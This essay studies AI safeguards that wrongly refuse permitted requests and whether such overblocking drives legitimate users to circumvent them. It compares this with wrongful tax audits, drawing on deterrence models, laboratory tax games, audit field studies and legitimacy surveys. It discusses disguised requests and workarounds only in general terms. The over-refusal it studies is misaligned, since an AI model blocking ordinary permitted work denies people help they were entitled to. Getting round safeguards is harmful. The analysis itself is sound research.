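Sherman also distinguished defiance by the punished individual from defiance by a whole group. According to the abstract of his 1993 article, a punishment may secure the community's compliance while losing that of the person punished. Bouffard and Piquero wrote that nobody had tested the complete theory, and they found promising but partial support for it in records and interviews from 212 men in Philadelphia.

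Defiance theory fits everyday refusals poorly. A student who asks how to secure a server has nothing to be ashamed of, and a notice that another model will answer her does little to label her a criminal. A ban for suspected cybercrime carries more stigma, especially if her employer hears of it. The theory may therefore better explain reactions to rare, severe sanctions than to frequent, mild ones.

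### The compliance budget

Friction alone may be enough to explain why people get around security rules. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the benefits and drawbacks they expected for themselves and for the company. The paper concludes that people comply until the friction from security rules reaches a limit, after which compliance declines.

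On this account, an employee may think a rule is fair and still ignore it when a deadline is close. *Comply or die is dead* describes later interviews with 126 employees, which also suggest that one reason people break rules is that security conflicts with productive work.

If AI safeguards draw on the same budget, the tenth wrongful block should reduce compliance more than the first. Friction the provider did not cause may also use up the budget. An employee who has spent the morning on expired passwords and failed logins may have little patience left when a chatbot refuses her first question. Correct but tiresome checks use up the budget too, so a provider could exhaust it with few false positives.

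Small design changes can make wrongful blocks less disruptive. An analysis of login records led researchers to question locking users out after three wrong passwords, according to a case study for Britain's REF, a national assessment of university research. The researchers found that allowing ten attempts took less time away from people's work.

The budget and legitimacy accounts imply different remedies. Suppose one provider keeps its rate of wrongful blocks but adds a clear explanation and a human review that takes two days. Another explains nothing but immediately supplies a good answer from a second model. If Tyler's legitimacy account is right, circumvention should fall more at the first provider. If the budget account is right, it should fall more at the second, whose users lose less time.

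### How far the tax analogy holds

The prediction that wrongful penalties increase compliance depends on the taxpayer always being able to reduce her fine by reporting more of her income, even when the audit is wrong. In the example above, each additional 1,000 she reports cuts the wrongful fine by 500. Most AI safeguards offer no similar option. A wrongly blocked user was already following the policy, so she can't avoid the next block by complying more. Unless she circumvents the safeguard, she can only rephrase honestly, apply for looser limits or avoid the topic. Avoiding the topic is like declaring income she never earned, because it protects her even though the policy doesn't require it.

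Her situation is closer to a choice between obeying a law and breaking it, and economists who study that choice usually reach the opposite conclusion from the tax model. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the standard prediction that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. Let *g* be the chance that a guilty person is punished, *h* the chance that an innocent person is, and *F* the size of the punishment. A person who cares only about average outcomes will offend if her gain exceeds *F*(*g* − *h*). With invented values of *F* = 100, *g* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.1, the law deters anyone who would gain less than 50. If *h* rises to 0.3, it deters only those who would gain less than 30. Lowering *g* from 0.6 to 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

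In experiments where participants could steal from one another, Rizzolli and Stanca found that punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty both weakened deterrence, and that punishing the innocent weakened it more. With AI safeguards, obeying corresponds to asking openly and offending corresponds to disguising the request. Wrongful blocks make open requests fail more often, so asking openly becomes less attractive relative to disguising the request.

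*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) questions the conventional view that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. One reason for doubt is that some mistakes affect the guilty and the innocent alike. The police may arrest a person for a stranger's burglary whether or not she has committed one of her own, and such errors do not make honesty less attractive relative to crime. Similarly, wrongful blocks give an AI user no reason to disguise her requests if disguised requests are wrongly blocked as often as open ones. If a disguise reliably avoids the blocks, each additional wrongful block gives her more reason to use one.

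Users also learn more from a block than taxpayers learn from a random audit. A virologist whose question about a harmless virus is blocked learns that similar questions will probably be blocked too, whereas a taxpayer audited at random learns nothing about her chance of being audited next year. A wrongful block therefore gives even a user who doesn't care about fairness a reason to change her behaviour. She can also test a workaround within seconds, while a tax evader may wait years to learn whether she will be caught.

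Conscience is also likely to deter legitimate users less than it deters tax evaders. A tax evader keeps money she owes, while a legitimate user who disguises a permitted question gets only what the policy was meant to allow her. She may break a rule against bypassing safeguards, but she can easily tell herself that nobody is harmed. Sandmo's conscience tax would therefore be small when the block is wrong.

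The tax model applies better to suspensions and bans. Where these depend on a threshold of suspicious activity, a user can lower her risk by sending fewer borderline requests, somewhat as a taxpayer can choose how much to report. A cautious user who fears a wrongful ban may well become more careful, as the model predicts. But if the requests she gives up are legitimate, she loses useful answers and the provider gains no safety.

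### How a workaround becomes a habit

A simple calculation can show why circumvention might persist. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a user needs 60 minutes to learn a workaround, that each use of it then takes 1 minute, and that each wrongful block otherwise costs her 10 minutes. After *n* wrongful blocks she has lost 10*n* minutes without the workaround, or 60 + *n* minutes with it:

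| Wrongful blocks | Minutes lost without the workaround | Minutes lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 63 |
| 6 | 60 | 66 |
| 7 | 70 | 67 |
| 20 | 200 | 80 |

Learning the workaround saves time overall from the seventh wrongful block. In general, it does so once the number of blocks, *n*, is greater than *L*/(*b* − *u*), where *L* is the time needed to learn the workaround, *b* the time lost to each block and *u* the time each use takes. The imaginary virologist, who met two wrongful blocks a day, would reach the seventh on her fourth day. The ordinary user, with one wrongful block in nearly three years, would need about 19 years.

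Users do not know in advance how many blocks they will face. A user who considers only the current block will compare 61 minutes with 10 and never learn the workaround, while one who expects dozens of blocks may learn it after the first.

The result is sensitive to how long the workaround takes to learn. If a colleague can teach it in 10 minutes, it saves time overall from the second block. This is one way a few heavily blocked users could spread circumvention to others who are rarely blocked. If a fallback reduces the time lost per block to 2 minutes, the workaround saves time overall only from the 61st block. If applying for verified access takes 45 minutes and ends the wrongful blocks, it saves time overall from the fifth block and takes less total time than the workaround from the start.

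The calculation leaves out conscience and the risk of a ban. It also assumes that the user loses nothing by asking openly, so she has no reason to disguise a request before a safeguard has blocked it. If each block counted against her account, she might disguise sensitive questions from the start. A penalty meant to discourage misuse could therefore push a legitimate user towards concealment.

She has to spend the 60 minutes learning the workaround only once, and she can then use it to evade correct blocks too. Suppose she occasionally wants an answer that the policy rightly forbids, and would spend up to 15 minutes to get it. Before she learned the workaround, getting that answer would have taken her 61 minutes, so the safeguard stopped her. Now it takes 1 minute. Even if the provider eliminates every wrongful block the next day, she can still evade the correct ones in 1 minute until the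 provider finds a way to close the workaround.

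## Experiments with wrongful tax penalties

The tax models do not show whether caution or resentment is stronger, so Lancee and colleagues ran an experiment that measured both. They recruited 501 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

### The design

Each participant played 18 rounds of a tax game. In every round they received between 20,000 and 30,000 units of play money and chose how much of it to declare. The tax rate was 25%, and the chance of an audit was 40%. If an audit found undeclared income, they paid twice the tax they had evaded.

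The researchers varied the probability *q* that an audit would overestimate a participant's income (0, 10% or 50%) and the size *α* of the overestimate (10% or 50% of true income). Participants saw both values on screen before each declaration, and everyone played each combination several times in random order. After each round, they learned whether they had been audited and whether the audit had overestimated their income.

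The 9,018 declarations led to 2,757 accurate audits and 928 wrongful ones. Because participants received accurate or wrongful audits at random, the researchers could attribute later differences in behaviour to the audits. This is difficult with real tax records, because tax offices usually choose whom to audit and rarely know anyone's true income. However, the stakes were low, since the bonus that depended on participants' decisions averaged 54 pence, on top of a fixed £1.80.

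### The threat of a wrongful audit

Participants declared about 76% of their income when every audit was accurate, and 3 to 4 percentage points more when wrongful audits were possible. The table compares this rise with the prediction of the standard model, which leaves out resentment:

| Average overestimate per audit (*q* × *α*) | Predicted rise, in points | Observed rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
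| 1% | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 or 9.5, depending on *q* and *α* | 3.7 |
| 25% | 35.5 | 4.2 |

Participants reacted to the possibility of a mistake but paid little attention to how likely or how large it was. Raising *q* from 10% to 50% added only 1.6 points, and raising *α* added nothing. Lancee and colleagues suggest two explanations, and the data fit either one. Resentment may have offset much of the extra caution that large errors should have produced, and people may also exaggerate the difference between no risk and a small one.

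In a further analysis, the researchers separated the decision to hide any income from the decision about how much to hide. When wrongful audits were possible, participants were somewhat more likely to hide income, but those who did so hid about 10 points less of it. Average compliance rose even though fewer participants were completely honest. For legitimate AI users, the decision to start circumventing safeguards is again the important one.

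### The next declaration

Experiencing a wrongful audit had the opposite effect to the threat of one. Compared with participants who had no audit, those who had just had a wrongful one reduced their next declaration by 6.5 points, and those who had just had an accurate one reduced it by 1.5. (The paper's summary gives the drop as at least 7 points, slightly more than its own table supports.)

Some of this drop came from changes in the announced risk of a wrongful audit, not from resentment. Wrongful audits could happen only in rounds that carried such a risk, when participants were already declaring more, and the risk was often lower in the next round. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that these changes account for one to two of the 6.5 points.

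The rest of the result looks fairly robust. The drop was slightly larger when the researchers left out the 86 participants who declared everything in all 18 rounds. When they counted only whether each declaration went up or down, the drop after accurate audits disappeared, but the one after wrongful audits remained.

The size of the overestimate made no difference as a threat, and it may have made only a small difference after the event. Among participants who had declared the same share of their income, the coefficients in Lancee and colleagues' paper imply that declarations fell about 2 points further after a 10% overestimate than after an accurate audit, and about 4 points further after a 50% overestimate. The paper reports larger gaps, of 8 and 30 points, among participants who had paid the same fine relative to their income, but those participants may have behaved very differently. An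 honest taxpayer whose income is overestimated by half pays the same fine as a cheat who hid half her income and had an accurate audit. The honest taxpayer can only lower her next declaration, while the cheat can raise hers a lot, so a large gap would appear even without resentment.

Lancee and colleagues did not measure how long the drop lasted beyond the next declaration. If it lasted for only one declaration, wrongful audits reduced average compliance by about 0.7 points, since about one declaration in ten led to such an audit. That is much less than the roughly 3 points that the threat added.

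This calculation could miss a slower loss of goodwill. Every participant faced the risk of wrongful audits in most rounds, so lasting resentment would also have lowered declarations in the rounds with only accurate audits. Comparing the two kinds of round cannot reveal such an effect. Resentment could explain why declarations fell by about 0.2 points per round, or nearly 4 points over the game, but so could practice or boredom. A separate group that never faced wrongful audits would have helped distinguish these explanations.

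### Resentment, lost money and bomb craters

Participants in tax experiments often declare less after accurate audits too, which suggests that resentment of mistakes is not the only cause. Another possible cause is *loss repair*, in which people evade more later to recover the money they lost to a fine. A third is the *bomb-crater effect*, named after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. Taxpayers who reason this way feel safe immediately after an audit, although a recent audit does not make another less likely if audits are random.

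Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007) designed two experiments to compare these explanations in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*. Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2017) later examined the mistaken belief about chance more closely in *The bomb-crater effect of tax audits*. They rejected both explanations, according to Kasper and Rablen's (2022) review of the evidence, *Tax Compliance After An Audit*.

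A bomb-crater effect is unlikely after an AI refusal, because the refusal gives the user reason to expect more blocks on similar questions. Loss repair is more plausible, since a user who has lost ten minutes to a block may take a shortcut to make up the time. Of the three explanations, only resentment gives the provider reason to expect that fairer treatment would reduce circumvention even if users lost just as much time.

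Comparing wrongful audits with accurate ones helps remove the bomb-crater effect, because both should change beliefs about the next audit in much the same way. The difference between them was 5 points before adjustment for the announced risks. The comparison does not separate resentment from loss repair, because overestimates also made the fines larger.

The participants' own explanations also leave the motive unclear. About 15% said their main aim was to compensate for earlier rounds, and only about 1% named revenge, but the two can be hard to tell apart. One participant, for example, described clawing money back "purely as a fine for incompetence".

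Kasper and Rablen found direct evidence of the bomb-crater belief in a tax game with 273 people in Vienna. They paid participants for accurate estimates of their chance of an audit. In one group the chance was always 10%, and the researchers repeated this figure in every round. After an audit, participants still lowered their estimate by 4.3 percentage points and the share of income they declared by 13.2 points.

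Kasper and Alm reached a different conclusion in an experiment designed to test the effect. They found no significant difference in how audited and unaudited participants changed their declarations. Declarations in these games vary a lot from round to round, and someone who has just declared everything can only do so again or declare less.

This ceiling alone could make audits look harmful. When Kasper and Rablen tried to correct for it, the 13.2-point fall became a 7.3-point rise. The correction probably goes too far, because it leaves out participants who had declared everything before an audit but keeps those who had declared everything and had no audit. This gives the audited group more room to rise. It is therefore still uncertain whether accurate, random audits raise or lower compliance in the laboratory. The ceiling matters less when comparing wrongful with accurate audits, because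 it applied to both groups.

Kasper and Rablen also tested non-random audits in another group, where they audited the 10% of participants who declared the least in each round. After an audit, participants in this group declared 19.2 points more. They had learned that they were declaring less than others, and they could avoid the next audit by declaring more.

Targeted enforcement might therefore increase compliance among AI users too, provided that following the policy makes a block less likely. A virologist who is blocked because of her subject cannot reduce her risk that way. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which the authority compares taxpayers without an unbiased measure of how much each is hiding. Selecting people for audit this way can reduce compliance and increase inequality.

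### Missed evasion and other errors

Audits can also err by finding too little. Kasper and Alm studied this in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, with 333 participants over 28 rounds. Their audits detected between 30% and 100% of a participant's hidden income. After an audit that found everything, participants declared about 4 points more in the next round. Kasper and Alm extrapolate that an audit that found nothing would lower the next declaration by about 5 points, although no audit in the game found less than 30%. The effect had disappeared by the second declaration after an audit.

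Both wrongful penalties and missed evasion can thus reduce compliance after an audit. An AI provider that loosened a safeguard to avoid wrongful blocks might lose some of the benefit if users noticed that the safeguard missed real misuse.

Experiments outside taxation support this, but their results differ on which error is worse. In *Judicial error and cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran used a game in which participants contribute to a common fund and an authority punishes those who hold back. Punishing contributors reduced cooperation as much as failing to punish free riders did, but participants given the choice preferred to prevent wrongful punishment. In Rizzolli and Stanca's theft experiments, punishing the innocent did more harm than letting the guilty go. In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Information quality, punishments and income inequality* from the New Zealand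 Association of Economists, punishment based on unreliable information reduced cooperation.

In all three settings, the prospect of wrongful punishment made people behave worse. The tax game differs because participants who were hiding income could reduce a wrongful fine by declaring more. Participants who already declared everything had no such option, and neither does a wrongly blocked AI user. The 3-to-4-point gain from the threat of wrongful audits is therefore probably a poor guide to how that user will react, and the drop after participants experienced a wrongful audit seems more relevant.

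### Delayed feedback

People can also comply more with an authority they consider less fair. In *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions* (Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler, 2016), 126 students played 22 rounds with a stated audit probability of about 15%. Half learned the result of any audit immediately, and the other half learned all results at the end. Those who waited paid 69.5% of the tax they owed, compared with 50.6% in the other group.

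The students who waited rated the tax authority's fairness at 4.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.4 among the others. They also thought audits were more likely and were more accepting of tax cheating in general. The gap in compliance grew during the game because payments fell among students with immediate feedback. These students could see that audits were rare, which may have made them less afraid of evading tax.

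Kogler and colleagues also compared an unfair loss with a neutral one. In five rounds, some students had to pay an unannounced extra tax, while others had their income cut by the same amount. The two groups complied at almost the same rate. The researchers suggest that five rounds may have been too few to provoke a reaction, and that students may have blamed the experimenter for both losses.

A refusal resembles the immediate feedback in this experiment, since a user finds out at once whether a request, open or disguised, has succeeded. A ban that follows weeks of silent account reviews is closer to delayed feedback. It might keep users cautious for longer even if they think it unfair. The experiment does not show whether that caution would last, because the students played no further rounds after learning their results. Kogler and colleagues warn that unfair delays might reduce compliance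 in the long run.

### Habits and skills

All these tax experiments lasted between about 20 and 90 minutes. They can show that a wrongful penalty changes the next decision, but they may be too short to show whether it creates a habit, which could take weeks or months to form.

Evasion in the games also requires no skill. Participants hide income by choosing a lower number, and practice doesn't make them better at it. Workarounds for AI safeguards take time to learn but stay useful afterwards, so the experiments could overstate how readily people start to circumvent safeguards and understate how long they continue.

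### People who stay honest

The result most awkward for the claim that overblocking spreads circumvention concerns the participants who complied most. Lancee and colleagues divided their sample into thirds by the average share of income that each person declared:

| Group | Average share declared | Change after accurate audit, in points | Change after wrongful audit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
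| Most compliant third | 97% | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Middle third | 80% | −5.6 | −9.1 |
| Least compliant third | 58% | −2.4 | −4.7 |

The changes are relative to participants who had no audit. In the most compliant third, neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. One honest participant called the overestimates unfair but added that this "does not justify 'cheating'". If legitimate AI users think the same way, overblocking may mainly affect people who were already willing to bend the rules. Even in the other two groups, the difference between wrongful and accurate audits was not statistically significant, although each group is only a third of the sample, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

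However, the most compliant third may look steadier than honest people in general, because the researchers grouped participants by their declarations across the whole game, including those made after wrongful audits. A participant who started out honest and then cheated out of resentment could have fallen into the middle third. About half of the most compliant third were the 86 people who declared everything in every round, so by definition their declarations did not change after an audit. The table shows that some people stay honest after wrongful penalties, but not how many of those who start out honest stay that way.

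Kasper and Alm avoided part of this problem by grouping participants according to the declaration they made just before an audit. The more compliant half reacted most. The researchers estimated that these participants would declare 7 points less after an audit that found nothing and about 4 points more after one that found everything.

They also looked at participants who had declared all their income up to their first audit. Of those who were honest in the first round, the 26 who were audited cut their next declaration by 21% on average, while the 49 who were not audited cut theirs by 24%. Audits therefore do not seem to have undermined honesty, but the groups were small and none of these audits accused an honest person of cheating. A better test would use Lancee and colleagues' public data to group participants by their behaviour before their first wrongful audit.

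Even the 86 participants who never hid anything faced only a mild test. The 928 wrongful audits average fewer than two per participant, whereas the hypothetical virologist in the earlier example was wrongly blocked twice a day.

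## Tax records: what people do after an audit

Unlike the laboratory games, tax records involve real money and cover the same people for years. But researchers see only what a taxpayer reported and what the auditor found, and auditors miss some evasion. A taxpayer who has a *clean audit*, one that ends without extra tax, may therefore be honest or may have evaded tax without being caught.

A clean audit takes up the taxpayer's time and causes worry but adds no tax, so it resembles a safeguard that delays a legitimate request and then allows it, rather than one that wrongly blocks it. The records also cover two groups who are closer to wrongly blocked AI users: Italians who received a mistaken tax demand, and low-income Americans who lost a tax credit after an audit by post.

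### The American decline after clean audits

The strongest sign that audits can backfire comes from self-employed Americans. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) estimates what happened after the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited their 2007 returns. The sample is about 7,500 people according to the abstract, but 2,453 audited and 6,922 unaudited taxpayers according to the 2019 working paper.

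The IRS picks returns that look risky, so audited taxpayers differ from others even before the audit. Beer and colleagues therefore matched each audited person with unaudited people who had similar risk scores, incomes and profit margins. They subtracted the change in the matched group's reported income from the change in the audited group's. For example, if audited taxpayers reported 5% less than before and their matches reported 20% less, the researchers would estimate that the audit raised reported income by 15 percentage points.

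On average, audits raised reported taxable income by about 15% after one year. After three years the working paper could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The average combines two opposite results:

| Outcome of the audit | Reported income after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax | +64% | +44% |
| No extra tax | −15% | −21% |

(The estimates appear to be differences in logarithms, in which case the 64% is nearer 90%. The correction hardly matters for the second row.)

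The estimated decline after clean audits is imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 29% for the first year and 4% to 38% for the third. When Beer and colleagues varied the matching method and the characteristics they matched on, the first-year estimate ranged from 13% to 21%.

A more serious problem is that the unaudited matches include both people who would have passed an audit and people who would have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest plumber earns and reports 70,000, while an evader earns 100,000 but also reports 70,000, so the two look alike on paper. A recession then cuts both incomes by a fifth. The plumber now reports 56,000, but the evader still earns 80,000 and can go on reporting 70,000. If the plumber has a clean audit and the evader is his unaudited match, the audit will seem to have cut the plumber's reported income by a fifth,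 although he is as honest as before. Beer and colleagues checked that the two groups' incomes had moved together before the audits, but the financial crisis came afterwards.

### Clean audits in Britain, Norway and Italy

Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, had already found a similar pattern in Britain, where the tax authority audits some people at random. People found compliant later complied less, and people found noncompliant complied more. Because the audits were random, the authority's choice of whom to audit can't explain the pattern. The problem of the missing verdicts remains, however, because Gemmell and Ratto compared people who had passed with all unaudited taxpayers, including those who would have failed an audit.

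Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, avoided this problem by using a larger set of audits from the same programme, which selected more than 53,000 returns over 11 years. They compared people who had already passed an audit with people who would pass one in a later year. In the year after the audited year, those who had passed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had before the audit, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had underpaid but received no penalty were 17 points more likely to do so.

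This measure records only whether a person's tax went up, so it could miss people whose tax was falling anyway and who cut it further. In another respect, though, the British audits are a reasonable test of resentment, because the authority used the same wording as in targeted audits and did not tell people it had picked them at random. Honest taxpayers therefore had as much reason as anyone to feel suspected.

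The Norwegian tax office randomly checked one line of people's tax returns, where they claim miscellaneous deductions. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, followed 2,238 people who could support their claims, which averaged about 22,000 kroner. The estimated effect of the audit on their claims a year later was a reduction of 400 kroner, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers matched audited and unaudited people more closely, the estimate became an increase of 513 kroner, which was not significant either. The check gave people little to resent, and some who passed may not have known about it, because the tax office already had their documents.

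The Italian evidence is the most relevant to wrongful blocks. Italy's tax agency sends the taxpayer a notice demanding a specific amount, and it can cancel the demand if she shows that it is based on a mistake. The agency cancelled its demand in about one in nine of the audits that Mazzolini and colleagues studied in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits*. Afterwards, these taxpayers reported 89 euros a year less income than they otherwise would have, which is trivial compared with the average of about 30,000 euros that audited taxpayers reported. Those whose audits ended with extra tax to pay reported between 1,900 and 3,600 euros more.

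Mazzolini and colleagues suggest that a mistaken demand may have led taxpayers to think audits more likely but inspectors less competent, and that these two reactions may have cancelled out. The result would be the same if most of these taxpayers were honest and stayed honest. They had all appealed successfully, so they may have been less resentful than people whose appeals fail or who never appeal. They are comparable to AI users whose bans are overturned, but not to most wrongly blocked users.

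Four of the five studies give estimates with standard errors for people who passed their audits. The intervals here are approximate:

| Study | Type of audit | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues, US | Targeted | Income −15% | −29% to −1% |
| Advani and colleagues, UK | Random | Chance of reporting more tax +1.2 points | −2.5 to +4.9 points |
| Hebous and colleagues, Norway | Random | Deductions −400 kroner | −1,600 to +800 kroner |
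| Mazzolini and colleagues, Italy | Targeted, demand cancelled | Income −89 euros | −1,270 to +1,090 euros |

The American and Italian results clearly differ, since a 15% fall in Italy would be about 4,500 euros, far outside the Italian interval. The British and Norwegian studies use measures that are harder to compare with income, but neither found a decline. It therefore seems unlikely that clean audits generally make people less compliant. The American decline may be real among the people the IRS targets, or it may come from imperfect matching.

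### What a failed audit reveals about intent

An audit that finds extra tax doesn't prove dishonesty. The Norwegian tax office fined only 1.5% of the people whose deductions it rejected, yet the group cut its claims by about 12% the following year. Hebous and colleagues think many had misunderstood the rules and learned them from the audit.

Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, examined intent more directly, using more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes in which tax officers recorded how serious any noncompliance was. Christiansen used these records to separate people who seemed to have made honest mistakes from people who seemed to have evaded on purpose. Over five years, those who seemed to have made honest mistakes paid additional tax equal to 3.4 times the amount the audit itself had added. The apparent evaders showed little or no lasting change.

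Advani and colleagues suggest another reason people pay more after failing an audit: the tax authority has learned what they earn. A pension changes little from year to year, so it is hard to hide again once an auditor has seen it. Income from self-employment varies more, so an unexplained drop attracts less attention. Consistent with this explanation, the effect of audits on reported pensions was still strong after six years, while the effect on reported self-employment income had nearly disappeared about three years after its peak.

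So people may comply better after an audit for reasons other than fear or goodwill. Explaining a policy might be enough to change the behaviour of AI users who broke it because they misunderstood it, if they resemble the Danes who made honest mistakes.

### Audits by post

By 2023 the IRS was conducting about 85% of its audits of individuals by mail. A mail audit costs it $564 on average, and a face-to-face audit costs $6,418. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of audit using data on about 380,000 self-employed Americans, most of whom were not audited. They reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 characteristics, including their risk scores.

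The results for 2014 returns depended on whether the audit began before or after the taxpayer had filed her next return:

| | Audit began before the next return | Audit began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Tax reported +42% over two years | +21% |
| By post | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second | +26% in the first year after the audit |

Early postal audits reduced reported tax by only $71 in the first year and $127 in the second, but they make up about half of all postal audits. The pattern was similar for returns from 2010 to 2013.

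Late postal audits are just as impersonal, yet they raised the tax people reported, so the decline doesn't show that people dislike impersonal enforcement, which would include automated safeguards. Beer and colleagues also ruled out differences in the tax issues under examination, and they leave the cause open. Most of the decline came from people who reported either no taxable income or more than $70,000.

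In a survey of people whom the IRS had audited by post, most said they had not been audited. Many may not realise that a postal audit is an audit, and people who take the letter for routine paperwork have little reason to resent it as an accusation.

The comparison also combines audits that found extra tax with audits that found none. Early postal audits could have made honest people less compliant, or they could have failed to deter evaders whom a visiting auditor would have caught.

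### Giving up a tax credit

After an audit, some people stop claiming money they may be entitled to. The Earned Income Tax Credit supplements the earnings of low- and moderate-income workers in the US, and the IRS often checks claims by post. In *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2019) compared audited claimants with similar unaudited ones, using parts of the selection process that were close to random. In the following years, the audited claimants were less likely to claim the credit and less likely to file a tax return at all.

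Many of them had lost the credit because they did not reply or did not send enough information, which does not show that they were ineligible. Beer and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of people who receive postal audit notices never respond. An eligible parent may ignore a letter she doesn't understand. If so, she loses the money, much as a legitimate user loses an answer, and is recorded as having failed the audit.

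Some of the withdrawal was probably justified, however, because some claimants were not entitled to the credit. Guyton and colleagues also found that other taxpayers became more likely to claim the same children. The original claim may have been wrong and the right parent then claimed the child, or a family may have moved a valid claim to a relative who had not had trouble with the IRS.

Leaving a tax credit unclaimed is comparable to abandoning an AI tool. Neither breaks a rule, so an authority that looks only for violations will see an improvement. If a provider tightens a safeguard and then sees fewer blocked requests from virologists, the virologists may have learned to comply, found a workaround or stopped asking. The tax credit study suggests that the possibility that people have stopped asking deserves attention, especially among those who find it hard to contest a decision.

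### Resentment, or a lesson in evasion

If the American decline after clean audits is real, honest people may have resented the audit and begun to evade, or evaders may have learned that auditors miss things and hidden more. Laboratory games support both explanations, since compliance fell after wrongful penalties and was lower after audits that missed more evasion.

The size of the decline cannot show which is right. Let *s* be the share of people with clean audits who were in fact evading, *e* the change in income reported by these evaders, and *h* the change among honest people. If both groups report similar incomes on average, the overall change is:

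*s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *h* = −15%

If half the group were evaders, the equation would hold when either the evaders or the honest people cut their reported income by 30% and the others changed nothing.

Most of the American audits were still open when the taxpayers filed their next return. An evader might have guessed from the questions that the auditor had missed something, but she could not yet be sure, whereas an honest person could already be annoyed. The first-year decline therefore fits resentment somewhat better than it fits evaders learning that they had escaped detection, but it could also result from the flawed matching.

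The British evidence points the other way. According to Gemmell's summary of the study with Ratto, some taxpayers reacted most clearly after the authority had reached its verdict, which is when an evader learns that she has escaped. (An honest person might also become angry at that point, on learning that months of paperwork had been for nothing.)

Christiansen's results make the learning explanation slightly less convincing. If deliberate evaders hardly change their behaviour after an auditor catches them, it is unclear why they would change it much after an auditor misses them. However, an evader might hide more if she stops expecting to be caught, even if she already hid as much as she dared before.

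The studies that found no decline are evidence against both resentment and learning as general rules. Each would reduce compliance, so they cannot cancel each other out. If both occurred in Britain or Italy, something else, such as greater fear of the next audit, would have to raise compliance by about as much as they lowered it.

A third possibility is that some people reported less income without becoming less compliant. Beer and colleagues' group of people who owed no extra tax includes some whose tax bill the IRS reduced. Someone who learns that she has been overpaying will correctly report less income from then on. Other people with clean audits may have wrongly assumed that another audit was unlikely, as participants in some laboratory games did.

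If resentment is the explanation, needless checks on honest people do harm, and AI providers would reduce it by making checks fewer or more considerate. If evaders are learning from audits that miss their evasion, the harm comes from false negatives, and reducing wrongful blocks would not help.

### A design that could separate the two

Researchers would need to identify honest taxpayers without relying on the audit. They could use bank and customer records to estimate the true income of each person in a large group of taxpayers. They would then sort people into honest reporters and evaders, keep this information from the auditors, and let the tax authority audit a random sample of each group. A few years later, they would compare reported with true income again for both audited and unaudited people. They could also randomly vary how thorough the audits were and whether a clean audit ended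 with an explanation and an apology.

The two explanations then predict different results:

| | If honest people resent audits | If evaders learn that audits miss things |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people after a clean audit | Comply less | No change |
| Evaders after a clean audit | Little change | Comply less |
| Effect of an apology | Smaller decline | No difference |
| Effect of more thorough audits | Possibly more resentment | Fewer evaders escape, so a smaller decline |

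None of the field studies here has all these features. Christiansen's comes closest because it combines random audits with a judgement of intent, but that judgement is available only for people who failed the audit. Real tax authorities might also refuse to withhold evidence of evasion from their auditors.

An AI provider could run part of this test more easily. It could group users by their behaviour before any block, randomly assign their accounts slightly different classifier thresholds, and compare what they do over the following months. If more users who had never tried to disguise a request began to do so under the stricter threshold, an existing habit of evasion could hardly be the cause. The provider would still have to distinguish disguised requests from honest rephrasing, and it could not observe users after they left.

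## Surveys and field trials of fair treatment

Tax records show what people did after an audit, but not whether they thought it was fair. The best-known survey to ask about fairness is Tom Tyler's study of Chicago, published as *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked whether people felt obliged to obey the law, what they thought of the police and courts, how likely offenders were to get caught, and whether each offence was morally wrong.

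People who saw the authorities as more legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even when Tyler compared people with similar views about morality and the risk of getting caught. Legitimacy was linked to obeying the law less strongly than personal morality was, but more strongly than fear of punishment. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts between the two interviews, later views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether the outcome had gone their way.

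This suggests that a provider can wrongly block a user without losing much goodwill if it handles the block fairly. But Tyler relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. People who want to appear law-abiding may exaggerate both their respect for the law and their obedience to it, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

### Tax surveys

Hartner and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in two Australian surveys conducted between 2000 and 2002. They distinguished deference to the tax office, which meant paying with goodwill and accepting its authority, from defiance, which meant distrusting it, not caring about doing the right thing, or enjoying the search for loopholes. People who thought the office's procedures were fair were much more deferential and less defiant, but only defiance was clearly linked to admitted non-compliance.

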